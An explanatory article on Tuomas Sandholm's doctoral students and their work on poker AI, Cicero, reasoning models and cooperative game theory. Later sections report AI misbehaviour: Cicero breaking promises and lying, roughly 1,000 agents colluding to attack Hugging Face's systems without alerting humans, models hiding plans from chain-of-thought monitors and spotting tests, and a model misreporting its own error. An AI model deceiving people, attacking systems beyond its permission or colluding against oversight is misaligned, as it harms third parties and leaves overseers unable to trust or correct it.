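# Tuomas Sandholm's influence on strategic and multi-agent AI through his students

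## Who studied with Tuomas Sandholm, and what did his laboratory work on?

Tuomas Sandholm (born 1968) is a Finnish computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He works on the design of auctions and other markets, and on computational game theory, which uses computers to find good strategies when the best choice depends on what others choose. The public knows him mainly for Libratus and Pluribus, two programs that beat professional poker players in 2017 and 2019.

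Several of his doctoral students went on to shape other parts of artificial intelligence (AI). Noam Brown helped build Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy. He then worked at OpenAI on reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Vincent Conitzer and Kate Larson turned to cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can reach outcomes that benefit all parties. Christian Kroer and Gabriele Farina stayed closest to the laboratory's original subject, and they develop faster ways to compute strategies for games.

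### Career and companies

Sandholm earned a degree in industrial engineering from the Helsinki University of Technology in 1991 and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He joined Carnegie Mellon in 2001 (Spice, *AI Pioneer Tuomas Sandholm Receives Angel Jordan Professorship*, 2018). He founded and directs its Electronic Marketplaces Laboratory. In Aalto University's *Tuomas Sandholm applies game theory in his companies* (2020), he said he had always wanted to build real applications as well as develop theory, and he has founded several companies to do so.

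The earliest, CombineNet, ran combinatorial auctions, in which a bidder can name one price for a package of items. A trucking firm might offer a low price for a load from Chicago to Dallas only if it also wins a load for the way back, since otherwise the truck returns empty. The buyer must find the cheapest set of bids that covers every load, and the number of possible sets doubles with each extra bid. According to Sandholm's own *Biography*, CombineNet handled more than 800 such auctions before its sale in 2010, covering over $60 billion of spending and saving over $6 billion.

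His work on kidney exchange has a similar core. Many patients have a willing donor, often a relative, whose kidney their body would reject. An exchange arranges rings of such pairs, so that each donor gives to another pair's patient. It can also arrange chains, which start with a donor who has no paired patient and pass from pair to pair. Since 2010, Sandholm's algorithms have picked the combination of rings and chains for the United Network for Organ Sharing's national exchange. The exchange included 69% of US transplant centers in 2018 and 80% by the time of the *Biography*. Sandholm also co-invented chains that can continue indefinitely. *Professor Tuomas Sandholm Develops AI That Saves Lives*, the Alfred Kordelin Foundation's profile for a Finnish prize he won in 2025, credits chains with over 10,000 transplants worldwide.

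Both are mainly optimization problems, in which a computer chooses the best combination from the bids or pairs it has received. Strategy Robot, which Sandholm founded in 2018, instead sells game solving, mainly to the US Department of Defense for planning and war games. Outsiders know little about how well it works. When a CBS News reporter asked in *Can AI be trusted in warfare?* (2023) whether the results were reaching the Ukrainian military, Sandholm declined to comment.

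### The doctoral students

The Electronic Marketplaces Laboratory's roster lists eleven people who completed doctorates under Sandholm between 2004 and 2023. The jobs given below come from that roster and date from about 2024, so some may have changed.

| Student | Doctorate | Post on the roster | Co-adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate Larson | 2004 | Professor, University of Waterloo | |
| Vincent Conitzer | 2006 | Professor, Carnegie Mellon University | |
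| Andrew Gilpin | 2009 | Director, hedge fund in Princeton | |
| Michael Benisch | 2011 | Vice president of engineering, Woven by Toyota | Norman Sadeh |
| Abe Othman | 2012 | Co-founder, startup in the San Francisco Bay Area | |
| Sam Ganzfried | 2015 | Assistant professor, Florida International University | |
| John Dickerson | 2016 | Associate professor, University of Maryland | |
| Christian Kroer | 2018 | Assistant professor, Columbia University | |
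| Noam Brown | 2020 | Research scientist, OpenAI | |
| Ellen Vitercik | 2021 | Assistant professor, Stanford University | Nina Balcan |
| Gabriele Farina | 2023 | Assistant professor, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | |

Larson had already taken a master's degree with Sandholm in 1999, before Sandholm moved to Carnegie Mellon. Gilpin, Ganzfried and Brown worked in turn on the laboratory's poker programs. Dickerson worked on kidney exchange, and Vitercik on auctions and on algorithms that tune themselves from data. Seven of the eleven held university posts, and Brown was the only one working for a developer of large language models.

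The roster also lists four doctoral students who had not yet graduated (Brian Zhang, Ioannis Anagnostides, Carlos Martin and Siddharth Prasad, whom Balcan co-advised) and a postdoctoral researcher, Stephen McAleer. Graduates still write papers with the group. dblp's list of his publications, *Tuomas Sandholm*, includes two papers from February 2025 alone that Zhang, Anagnostides, Farina, Conitzer and Sandholm wrote with others.

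### Hidden information, equilibrium and regret

Poker is an imperfect-information game because players cannot see each other's cards. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, so a program can work out a good move from the position alone. A poker player who always bets with strong cards and never with weak ones reveals which they hold, so a good player must sometimes bluff, at a frequency the opponent cannot exploit. Jason Les, one of the professionals who lost to Libratus, told CBS News that an AI can play a certain hand 13% of the time as part of a strategy too complex for a person to manage.

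The standard definition of good play in such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is most useful in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain equals the other's loss. In these games, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee no longer holds with three or more players, because the others can change their strategies in ways that hurt a player who still follows the equilibrium.

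Exploitability is how much a strategy loses, compared with equilibrium play, against the opponent best able to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player chooses each move a third of the time and breaks even. Someone who always plays rock loses one point a round to an opponent who always plays paper, so their exploitability is 1. Someone who plays rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time loses half the rounds against that opponent and wins a quarter, so their exploitability is 0.25.

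A program can approach equilibrium by tracking regret, which is how much better a player would have done by always choosing some other action. If a player scores 50 in a round where another action would have scored 100, the regret for that other action grows by 50. A simple rule called regret matching picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the total regrets are 50 for calling and 150 for raising, the program calls a quarter of the time and raises three quarters of the time. When two programs play a zero-sum game against each other and neither one's average regret exceeds a small number ε, their average strategies over all rounds form an equilibrium to within 2ε, though their strategies in the final round may still be poor.

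This rule does not scale directly to poker, because a complete plan for the game specifies an action for every hand and every history of bets, and there are far too many plans to keep a total for each. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) instead keeps a separate total at every decision point. It weights each payoff by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that point if the player were trying to reach it. The regret for the whole game is at most the sum of these local regrets, so it can be driven down by reducing each local regret separately.

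Martin Zinkevich, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta published CFR in 2007. Bowling, a Carnegie Mellon graduate, later led the group that essentially solved two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, a result that Sandholm called a significant milestone, as Spice reported in *Solution to Simplest Poker Game Is Just the Beginning* (2015). When CFR appeared, Sandholm's group was working on a different approach. Gilpin and Sandholm, with the mathematicians Samid Hoda and Javier Peña, developed gradient-based methods, which search for an equilibrium by minimizing a smooth function. The publication list in the *Biography* dates the first version of this work to 2007 as well. Papers on regret minimization become common in the list only from 2014, when Brown begins to appear as an author.

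### Three steps for a game too large to solve

Libratus played two-player hold'em with no limit on bets. The full game has 10^161 decision points, according to Sandholm in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, and even CFR cannot handle it. So the laboratory shrank the game, solved the small version, and then improved on that solution during play.

Abstraction shrinks a game by treating similar situations as one. Sometimes this loses no accuracy. Before any shared cards appear, the ace and king of hearts are worth as much as the ace and king of spades, so the 1,326 possible starting hands reduce to 169 kinds. Gilpin and Sandholm automated the search for these equivalences in *Lossless abstraction of imperfect information games* (2007). Later stages of the game need rougher grouping, which loses some accuracy by combining hands with similar but unequal prospects. The program also has to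 limit bet sizes, perhaps to half the pot, the whole pot and everything the player has, though the rules allow thousands of amounts.

An equilibrium-finding algorithm then runs on the small game before the match starts. Its output, the blueprint, gives a strategy for every situation in the abstraction, but not for bet sizes that the abstraction leaves out. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2013) worked on rules for translating an opponent's bet of such a size into one that the abstraction includes. The translated bet is still the wrong size, though, and a skilled opponent can look for amounts that the program handles badly.

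Refining the strategy during play helps with part of this problem. Fewer continuations remain near the end of a hand, so the program can solve them again in finer detail. Ganzfried and Sandholm published a version of this method for the last stage of a hand in 2015. A chess program can analyze a position without considering how it arose, but in poker the right way to play the end of a hand depends on what the player would have done with other cards and what the opponent could have gained by acting differently earlier. A newly computed strategy for the ending can therefore be more exploitable than the blueprint it replaces. Brown and Sandholm found ways to guard against this, and Libratus used them.

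### Why one laboratory designed markets and played poker

Mechanism design means choosing a game's rules so that self-interested players produce a good outcome. In a second-price auction, the usual example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at $100 does best to bid $100. Bidding more would change the result only by making them pay over $100, and bidding less would change it only by losing them a painting they could have bought for under $100.

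The link with poker is fairly direct. A bidder's valuation is private, like a hand of cards, and judging a set of rules requires predicting how people will play under it. Computing an equilibrium is one way to make that prediction. Both kinds of work also use the same tools for searching very large sets of possibilities.

In kidney exchange, optimizing the matches does not fix hospitals' incentives. According to Coconote's *Game Theory, AI, and Kidney Exchange* (2025), a set of notes on an interview with Sandholm, hospitals often match their easy pairs in-house first, so the national algorithm finds the best combination in a pool that lacks those pairs. Sandholm has suggested a system of credits to reward hospitals for better behavior, but it is still only a concept.

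Sandholm and Conitzer began studying automated mechanism design in 2001, according to the speaker's note to Sandholm's *New Results on Real-Time Reasoning in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026). In this approach, a computer searches for the best rules for one particular setting. Economists had usually looked for rules that work across a whole class of settings, and for some classes they had proved that no such rules exist. For instance, a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that no general mechanism always produces efficient trade between a buyer and a seller with private valuations if both take part freely and nobody subsidizes the deal. Such a mechanism can still exist for individual cases within the class, and Othman and Sandholm examined how often this happens in a 2009 paper.

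The two lines of work later merged. In a 2023 paper, Zhang, Farina, McAleer, Conitzer, Sandholm and others recast the search for an optimal mechanism as a two-player zero-sum game, so that learning algorithms for such games could find one.

### Sandholm's aims and his views on AI risk

Sandholm used poker as a test, but he wanted algorithms that did not depend on it. His *Biography* lists possible uses including negotiation, pricing, cybersecurity, political campaigns, medical treatment planning and defense. He explained his reasoning in *The State of Representing and Solving Imperfect-Information Games*, a talk at Stanford in January 2025. He said people have used game theory on models small enough to solve by hand, then applied the insights with judgment. He wants computers to solve the real situation in full detail, or a large and faithful abstraction of it.

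The applications reported so far are narrower than those listed. In late 2018, Sandholm said that game solving had almost no applications yet. By the time of the Stanford talk, he reported several successful products from Strategy Robot, all for defense.

In the same 2018 conversation, he called the misalignment of AI systems with human values a fairly theoretical worry and said he had not encountered it in decades of building real systems. He did understand how it could happen. In the late 1980s, someone proposed that his software for trucking companies maximize the use of the trucks, and he pointed out that the best solution would be to fill them up and drive in circles without delivering anything. He accepted that an AI would pursue a wrong objective harder than a person would, but he considered nuclear war and climate change the main threats to humanity.

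*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), a later paper that Sandholm co-authored, deals with the same mechanism in language models. Ted Moskovitz is the first author and McAleer the last, according to dblp. The paper concerns training a language model to score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. One paper with seven authors is weak evidence that Sandholm changed his mind, but it does show that the problem occurs in a practical system.

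Speaking to CBS News about war in 2023, Sandholm supported human oversight of AI and also wanted AI to oversee humans, because, he said, people make almost all the mistakes he sees. He expected the balance between the two to shift over time. He was kept up at night by the possibility that the United States would fall behind China in military decision-making AI. That concern is an argument for building such AI faster, which is consistent with his business interests.

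The 2025 interview notes from Coconote summarize Sandholm's most recent views in some detail, though not in his own words. He thought people should set the goals, such as whether a kidney exchange maximizes the number of transplants or the years of life gained, and algorithms should find ways to achieve them. He considered language models useful but less reliable for strategy than programs that compute directly from the rules of a game, a view somewhat at odds with the path Brown took. The risk he described in most detail was that heavy use of such tools weakens people's abilities. He had seen students do well on homework, where they could use the tools, but worse on exams.

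## How did Noam Brown get from poker to Cicero and OpenAI's reasoning models?

In 2015, four professional players beat Claudico, a program for two-player no-limit hold'em poker that Noam Brown had built with Sandholm and Sam Ganzfried. Claudico lost about 9 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

In a 2023 talk at Stanford, Brown explained what he took from the defeat. The program could train on thousands of processors for two months, but during a match it acted almost instantly because it only looked up a stored answer. The humans would think for five seconds, or five minutes if the decision was hard. Brown wanted to know how much a program would gain from search, which means computing a better move during play.

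### What search was worth

He compared programs by their exploitability. Making the stored strategy 100 times larger cut exploitability by about half. Adding search cut it about sevenfold.

A sevenfold cut equals about 2.8 halvings (log2(7)). If each halving requires a strategy 100 times larger, matching search would require one roughly 400,000 times larger (100^2.8). Brown's figure was about 100,000. The difference matters little, since a 5.7-fold cut would give 100,000. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond any program that existed. In his first three or four years as a doctoral student, Brown had scaled up his programs about 100-fold.

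Go showed a similar pattern. AlphaGo Zero, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of about 5,200 with search and 3,000 without it. Superhuman play began at around 3,600. Brown cited a rule of thumb that doubling a program's size and training adds about 120 points. Closing a gap of 2,000 points that way would take about 17 doublings, again a factor of around 100,000.

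Poker researchers already knew about search, and Ganzfried and Sandholm had used a form of it for the end of a hand. Brown thought most researchers had underrated it, perhaps expecting only a tenfold gain. Search also made experiments slow and expensive, and the field's annual competition limited the computing power that programs could use during play.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Brown spent 2016 building search into a new program, Libratus. In a 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, he recalled that the team could not afford to hire professionals for practice matches. The team tested Libratus against older programs, but luck affects poker so much that he had little idea how strong Libratus was. He also feared that human opponents would find its weaknesses and adapt.

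In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals over 20 days. It beat each of them individually and won overall by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands. Training used no human games and cost about $100,000, according to *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, the slides for Brown's doctoral thesis.

Libratus searched to the end of the hand. With six players, that would have taken too much computation, so its successor, Pluribus, searched only a few moves ahead. Chess programs do the same, estimating the value of each position where the search stops. In poker, a position has no single value, because its value depends on which hands the players would have held when they reached it.

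Brown's slides illustrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which wins and losses involving scissors count double. At equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Suppose a program searches only as far as its own move and assumes that the opponent will then play the equilibrium. Rock, paper and scissors all have an expected value of zero, so playing rock 80% of the time seems as good as any other strategy. Pluribus instead let its imagined opponents choose among several strategies for the rest of the game. If the opponent in this example can switch to always playing paper, a player who chooses rock 80% of the time and the other moves 10% each loses 0.6 points a round on average, so the strategy can be identified as bad.

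In June 2019, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against 15 professionals, five at a time, and won. The evidence was weaker than for Libratus, whose win was statistically significant at 99.98%, compared with just above 95% for Pluribus. But Pluribus was far cheaper than Libratus. It cost under $150 to train and ran on 28 processor cores. Brown concluded that researchers could have built it 20 years earlier if they had known how.

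Pluribus played six-player poker, where equilibrium play doesn't carry the guarantee it has in two-player zero-sum games. The same algorithms still worked, perhaps because poker players have little opportunity to cooperate.

### Why Diplomacy needed human data

By then, Brown was at Facebook, now Meta, where he and his colleagues chose to work on the board game Diplomacy because they thought it was the hardest game for an AI. Seven players control the European powers just before the First World War. Each turn, they negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. To take a territory, a unit often needs support from another unit, which can belong to a different player. Players therefore make deals constantly, but nothing forces them to keep their word.

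Self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, had worked for poker without any human examples. In a two-player zero-sum game, it converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. When players can gain by cooperating, a program also has to fit its partners' expectations. Two drivers trained by self-play, for instance, might both settle on the left side of the road. This is an equilibrium because neither would gain by switching alone, but it would be disastrous in a country that drives on the right. Language is also a convention, and Brown pointed out that programs learning Diplomacy from scratch would have no reason to negotiate in English and would develop a code that humans could not understand.

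Imitating people did not solve the problem either. A program trained only to copy human games plays no better than the people who played them, and Brown's team found it easy to manipulate. An opponent could write "thanks for agreeing to support me" when the program had agreed to nothing. In the training data, such messages usually followed a real agreement, so the program would give the support even if that was a terrible move.

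### How Cicero worked

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, combined imitation with planning. The team trained it on about 50,000 human games. Before each message, it first predicted what every player would do that turn, based on the board, recent moves and its conversations.

It then improved these predictions with an algorithm called piKL (pronounced "pickle"). This is a form of self-play that penalizes departures from human behavior, and a number called lambda (λ) sets the size of the penalty. At λ = 0, piKL ignores the human data. As λ grows towards infinity, it copies people.

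Let τ(a) be the probability that a human would choose action a, and u(a) the action's expected value. If the other players' behavior is fixed, piKL chooses each action with a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ). Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, but B is worth one point more. piKL chooses B about 40% of the time with λ = 1, and 97% of the time with λ = 0.2. Because the other players are also adjusting, piKL repeats the calculation many times, using a method based on regret minimization, as the poker programs did. Brown said that the results predicted human moves better than imitation alone.

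Cicero planned its own move and the move it would try to get its conversation partner to make. The program wrote both out as text and passed them to a language model, which drafted messages to match. If Cicero planned to enter Belgium, for example, the model might draft a message asking France for support there. To train this model, the team labeled human messages with the moves that their senders probably intended, and removed as many lies as it could.

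Finally, Cicero filtered the drafts, in part to remove nonsense. The team added another filter after an early version, about to attack France, announced its hostile intentions and wrote, "You must be wiped from the board." This filter estimated how the other players would respond to a message and rejected it if the response would hurt Cicero's plan.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It finished in the top 10% of players, with more than double the average human score. Brown called this strong human play but not superhuman. No player identified Cicero as a program during the games, though the players were not looking for one. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 interview, Brown said that Cicero sometimes denied having written messages that were still visible in the chat. Players assumed they were talking to a person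 who was tired, drunk or teasing them.

### Was Cicero honest and cooperative?

Meta's researchers described Cicero's dialogue as largely honest and helpful. Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2024), arguing that Cicero had broken agreements and told outright falsehoods. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Meta did not address the examples in its reply, which said that Cicero was purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy, and that Meta had no plans to use the work in products.

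Brown's account of the design explains part of the disagreement. Cicero always based its messages on the moves it intended at the time, but it made a new plan whenever it sent or received a message. It could make a promise that matched its plan and break that promise minutes later. The filters also let it hide an attack by staying silent or sending a bland message. The North Sea case is harder to explain as a change of plan, since Cicero had already agreed to the invasion.

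Cicero's developers based its messages on its real intentions partly for technical reasons. The best Diplomacy players rarely lie, because lying makes others trust them less later in the game. Cicero estimated its own prospects without considering conversations, so it could not weigh that loss of trust against the immediate gain from a lie. Brown said that fixing this would have needed far more data.

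Wichayaporn Wongkamjan, Feng Gu and colleagues tested Cicero's communication in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They ran two dozen games between Cicero and people and found that it consistently outplayed them, but mainly through tactics. It was poor at both persuasion and deception. This is compatible with the findings in *AI Deception*, since a program can mislead people without being good at it. The results also suggest that Cicero's ranking is weaker evidence of cooperation than the choice of game might imply.

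Some AI safety researchers nevertheless liked the design, Brown told Latent Space, because an explicit plan steered what the language model wrote.

### From search to o1

In his Stanford talk, Brown said that AI still lacked a general way to improve its answers by doing more computation while answering. Poker and Go programs each used a search method built for that kind of game. Companies were spending millions of dollars to train language models that then answered almost immediately. He asked how much computation people would pay for to get a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

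Brown had discussed the same gap with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in late 2021. Brown said that very advanced AI was far away because language models had no general method of reasoning, and he expected finding one to take a long time. Sutskever agreed that they needed one, but thought that "maybe it's not that hard". Brown did not know at the time that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on the problem. Latent Space's hosts present this conversation as Sutskever convincing Brown, but in the interview Brown says only that his estimate was wrong.

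Brown joined OpenAI in 2023 and became convinced that autumn that the approach worked. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It writes out a long chain of thought before answering, and its results generally improve when it can think for longer. Brown had measured the benefit of longer thinking in poker, but the mechanism there was different. Libratus explored future moves in a game with known rules and looked for an equilibrium. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, teaches a reasoning model to write out useful steps on almost any subject.

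Much of what made o1 possible came from other people. Brown said that extra thinking would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, so reasoning models weren't feasible until language models improved. Many of OpenAI's reinforcement learning researchers expected to run short of training data and wanted models to learn more from what they had, rather than think for longer. Colleagues also disagreed about how much of the company's limited computing power to devote to the early results. The o1 researchers told Sequoia Capital that the model was not better than earlier models at every task.

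In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof supports Brown's expectation that AI would become useful on problems of this size, although it came from a competitor's model and Alpöge guided the approach.

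### Teams of agents

At OpenAI, Brown went on to lead a team working on multi-agent AI, in which several AI systems work together or compete. He told Latent Space that much of the field's earlier research had been too "heuristic", relying on hand-designed methods instead of ones that improve with more computation. He had once thought that a system needed an explicit model of the people and programs around it, but he now expected large models to learn to model them on their own. Cicero, which had separate parts for predicting, planning and writing, was closer to his earlier view.

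Brown did not expect self-play to do for language models what it had done for Go programs, since most tasks for language models are not two-player zero-sum games. He based his hopes for multi-agent AI on an analogy with civilization. People today can do far more than prehistoric people could, mainly because billions of people have cooperated, competed and built on each other's knowledge. He thought AI systems might advance similarly.

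By September 2026, Brown was describing agent teams in more practical terms. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Noam Brown* (2026) that a model does better when it thinks for longer, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Dividing the work among agents gets more thinking done in the same time, though less efficiently, because no single agent has all the context.

*OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说* (林, 2026), a Chinese version of the interview, gives some of Brown's figures for multiple agents. On some tests, four agents finished in half the time one agent needed, at twice the total cost. Sixteen agents were slightly less efficient. Web research divides up very well among agents, and mathematics fairly well. Brown guessed that 10,000 agents would be little help in writing a novel.

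Many multi-agent systems have a coordinator that assigns tasks and collects the results. OpenAI's agents can instead message each other at any time, and they work out much of their organization themselves. They formed hierarchies, including something like middle managers, though OpenAI had given them some guidance on communication and the models had been trained on a lot of text about how people organize work.

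The best-known test was the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution that about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours. The agents used 130 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), or about 13 million each. Brown thought the multi-agent system deserved less than 10% of the credit and the strength of the underlying model deserved most of it. His estimate is a judgment, because OpenAI had not tried the problem with a single agent.

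OpenAI also faced a different dispute over credit from outside the company. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem with Alpöge for a year. They put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster worried that the company had trained its model on them, according to *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI denied having seen the work, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

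### Testing models at different budgets

If more computation produces better answers, a single test score can mislead. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown gave the example of GPT-5.5, which scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on several published tests. GPT-5.4 had spent much longer thinking, and the improvement looked far larger once he accounted for that. He wants developers to plot scores against computation, or at least to state the computation budget.

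Brown sees the same gap in safety testing. AI companies check new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but their policies mostly do not specify how much computation the tests should use. A model that seems harmless with $10 of computation may be able to do much more with $10 million. In his 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he proposed that these policies account for expensive use.

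Other evaluators have reached similar conclusions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that tests with modest limits on computation understate what models can do in cybersecurity. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, cited Brown's criticism and agreed that scores at a fixed budget become less useful when performance keeps rising as the budget grows.

Full testing may not be practical, though. The only sure way to learn what a model can do in six months is to run it for six months, and OpenAI was releasing a new model every two or three months. Brown suggested testing up to a set budget and projecting the trend from there, but there is little research on how reliable such projections are.

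Brown tests new models by asking them to write poker programs. GPT-5.2 helped him build a solver for the final stage of a hand about five times faster than he could have alone, but he had to check whether its reports of what it had done were accurate. Another model gave the loss as $92 for a player who folds after putting $100 into the pot, and described the error as close enough. GPT-5.5 could write nearly a full poker solver with some guidance, but it could not invent a better algorithm than the published ones. Brown thought that within a year a model might reproduce essentially his whole doctoral thesis from a single request.

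### Brown on alignment

Brown thinks alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is still unsolved. Much of his discussion with Patel concerned an incident in which about 1,000 of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and none of them alerted a human. He blamed the model's goals rather than the use of many agents. Training had rewarded the model for succeeding at tasks, and reporting the other agents would only have made success harder.

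Cooperation still played a part. According to 许 in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, another Chinese version of the interview, OpenAI was testing the agents separately, but they found a way to communicate. Brown suspected that they worked together because OpenAI had trained its agents to be highly cooperative with each other. He defended this training because the alternative was to teach agents to oppose and deceive one another, and because aligning a thousand cooperative agents is much like aligning one. The incident shows the drawback of this training, since agents that share a bad goal will not expose each other. Brown said that people at OpenAI disagreed about the training.

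He also worried about losing the ability to read models' reasoning. A chain of thought can reveal that a model plans to cheat, but penalizing the model for what it writes there may teach it to hide the plan. Brown said there were already signs that models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor.

Tests of behavior can also mislead. Most of OpenAI's alignment measures had looked good before the Hugging Face incident, and staff underestimated the few that did not. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests. Brown described giving them a math problem and a folder containing the answer. They left the folder alone because they recognized it as a trap, so the result did not show whether they would cheat when nothing indicated that they were being checked.

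## How did Vincent Conitzer get from game theory to cooperative AI and AI ethics?

Vincent Conitzer joined Sandholm's laboratory in 2001, after a degree in applied mathematics at Harvard, and completed his doctorate in 2006. His thesis, *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, concerns groups that must make a joint decision, as in an election or auction, when only the members know what they want. In the acknowledgements, he thanked Sandholm for teaching him to take a loose idea and push it to its limits, and credited CombineNet, Sandholm's auction company, with teaching him how his work applied in practice.

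### Elections that are hard to manipulate

Suppose four people vote for A, three for B and two for C, and the candidate with the most votes wins. If C's two supporters prefer B to A, they can make B win by voting for B instead. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that every voting rule with three or more possible winners sometimes rewards insincere votes like these, unless one voter decides everything.

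Conitzer and Sandholm asked whether computational difficulty could offer some protection against dishonest voting, since a voter who could gain from lying may be unable to work out which lie to tell. In the first of these papers, *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, they found little protection against a single voter who knows everyone else's vote, because with few candidates the voter can try every possible ballot.

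The problem can be hard for a group whose votes have different weights, such as shareholders. Suppose each voter votes against one of three candidates, and the candidate with the fewest votes against them wins. A group that wants A to win must split its votes between B and C so that both end up with more votes against them than A. If the margins are tight, the group may need an exactly even split. Voters with weights 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 can split evenly (8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4), but no known method quickly finds such a split, or rules one out, for every long list of large numbers.

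Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm found in *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?* that manipulation becomes hard in this sense at three, four or seven candidates, depending on the voting rule. Under some rules, including the ordinary one where the candidate with the most votes wins, it never becomes hard, however many candidates there are.

A rule counts as hard in this sense if some elections under it are hard to manipulate, even if most are easy. Conitzer and Sandholm pointed out this weakness themselves in a 2006 paper, where they argued, partly from experiments, that no reasonable voting rule is usually hard to manipulate.

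### The optimal strategy to commit to

The same year, they published *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*. A player, called the leader, commits by fixing and announcing a strategy before the other player, the follower, chooses. The following game shows why this can help. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
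| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader should play Up, which gives the leader one point more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, so the leader gets 2 points.

If the leader can commit to Down, the follower's best reply is Right, and the leader gets 3. The leader can do even better by committing to a mixture. If the leader plays Down with probability p, the follower expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right, so Right is a best reply when p is at least one half. The leader then gets 4(1 − p) + 3p, or 4 − p, which is highest when p is exactly one half. This even mix gives the leader 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor. Without that assumption, the leader can play Down 51% of the time and get 3.49.

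For each of the follower's actions, the general method finds the mixture that gives the leader the highest payoff among those that make this action a best reply. It then picks the mixture with the highest payoff overall. In this game, the best mixture that leads to Left gives the leader 2, and the best one that leads to Right gives 3.5. Finding the best mixture for each action is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that the problem becomes hard with three players, or when the leader is unsure what the follower wants.

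### Security patrols

Security guards are often in the leader's position, because an attacker can watch them for weeks before acting. Suppose one patrol protects two airport terminals. An attacker would gain 3 from striking the first terminal when it is unguarded, 1 from striking the second when it is unguarded, and nothing from striking a guarded terminal. If the patrol always guards the first terminal, the attacker can gain 1 at the second. If the patrol chooses at random each day, with a three-quarters chance of guarding the first terminal and a one-quarter chance of guarding the second, an attack on either is worth 0.75 on average. An attacker who watches the patrol can learn these odds, but not which terminal it will guard on a given day.

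Guards rarely know exactly what an attacker wants, and Conitzer and Sandholm had shown that this is one of the computationally hard cases. Milind Tambe's group, then at the University of Southern California, developed a method that was still fast enough in practice. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using the group's software to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols.

Conitzer later worked with Tambe on the problem that an attacker may not have watched the guards before striking. In a 2011 paper with Dmytro Korzhyk and others, they showed that in many security games, the best strategy for the guards to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides choose at once. The guards can then use the same schedule whether or not the attacker has watched them. This result can fail if an attacker can strike several targets.

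According to Conitzer's CV, the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems gave the commitment paper a 2022 award for influential papers.

### Kate Larson and the start of cooperative AI

Kate Larson finished her doctorate in the same laboratory two years before Conitzer. In her thesis, *Mechanism Design for Computationally Limited Agents*, she questioned the common assumption in auction theory that bidders know what an item is worth to them. A trucking company, for example, may have to solve a difficult routing problem to find out what a contract is worth.

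This changes how bidders should behave. In a second-price auction, bidders who know their own valuation should bid it. But if someone bidding for a painting must first pay for an appraisal, the other bids matter, because the appraisal is a waste of money if a rival will certainly bid more than the painting could be worth. Larson and Sandholm found that bidders may even spend computing time working out a rival's valuation instead of their own. Conitzer's thesis also has a chapter on designing mechanisms for agents with limited computation, and he thanked Larson for their discussions.

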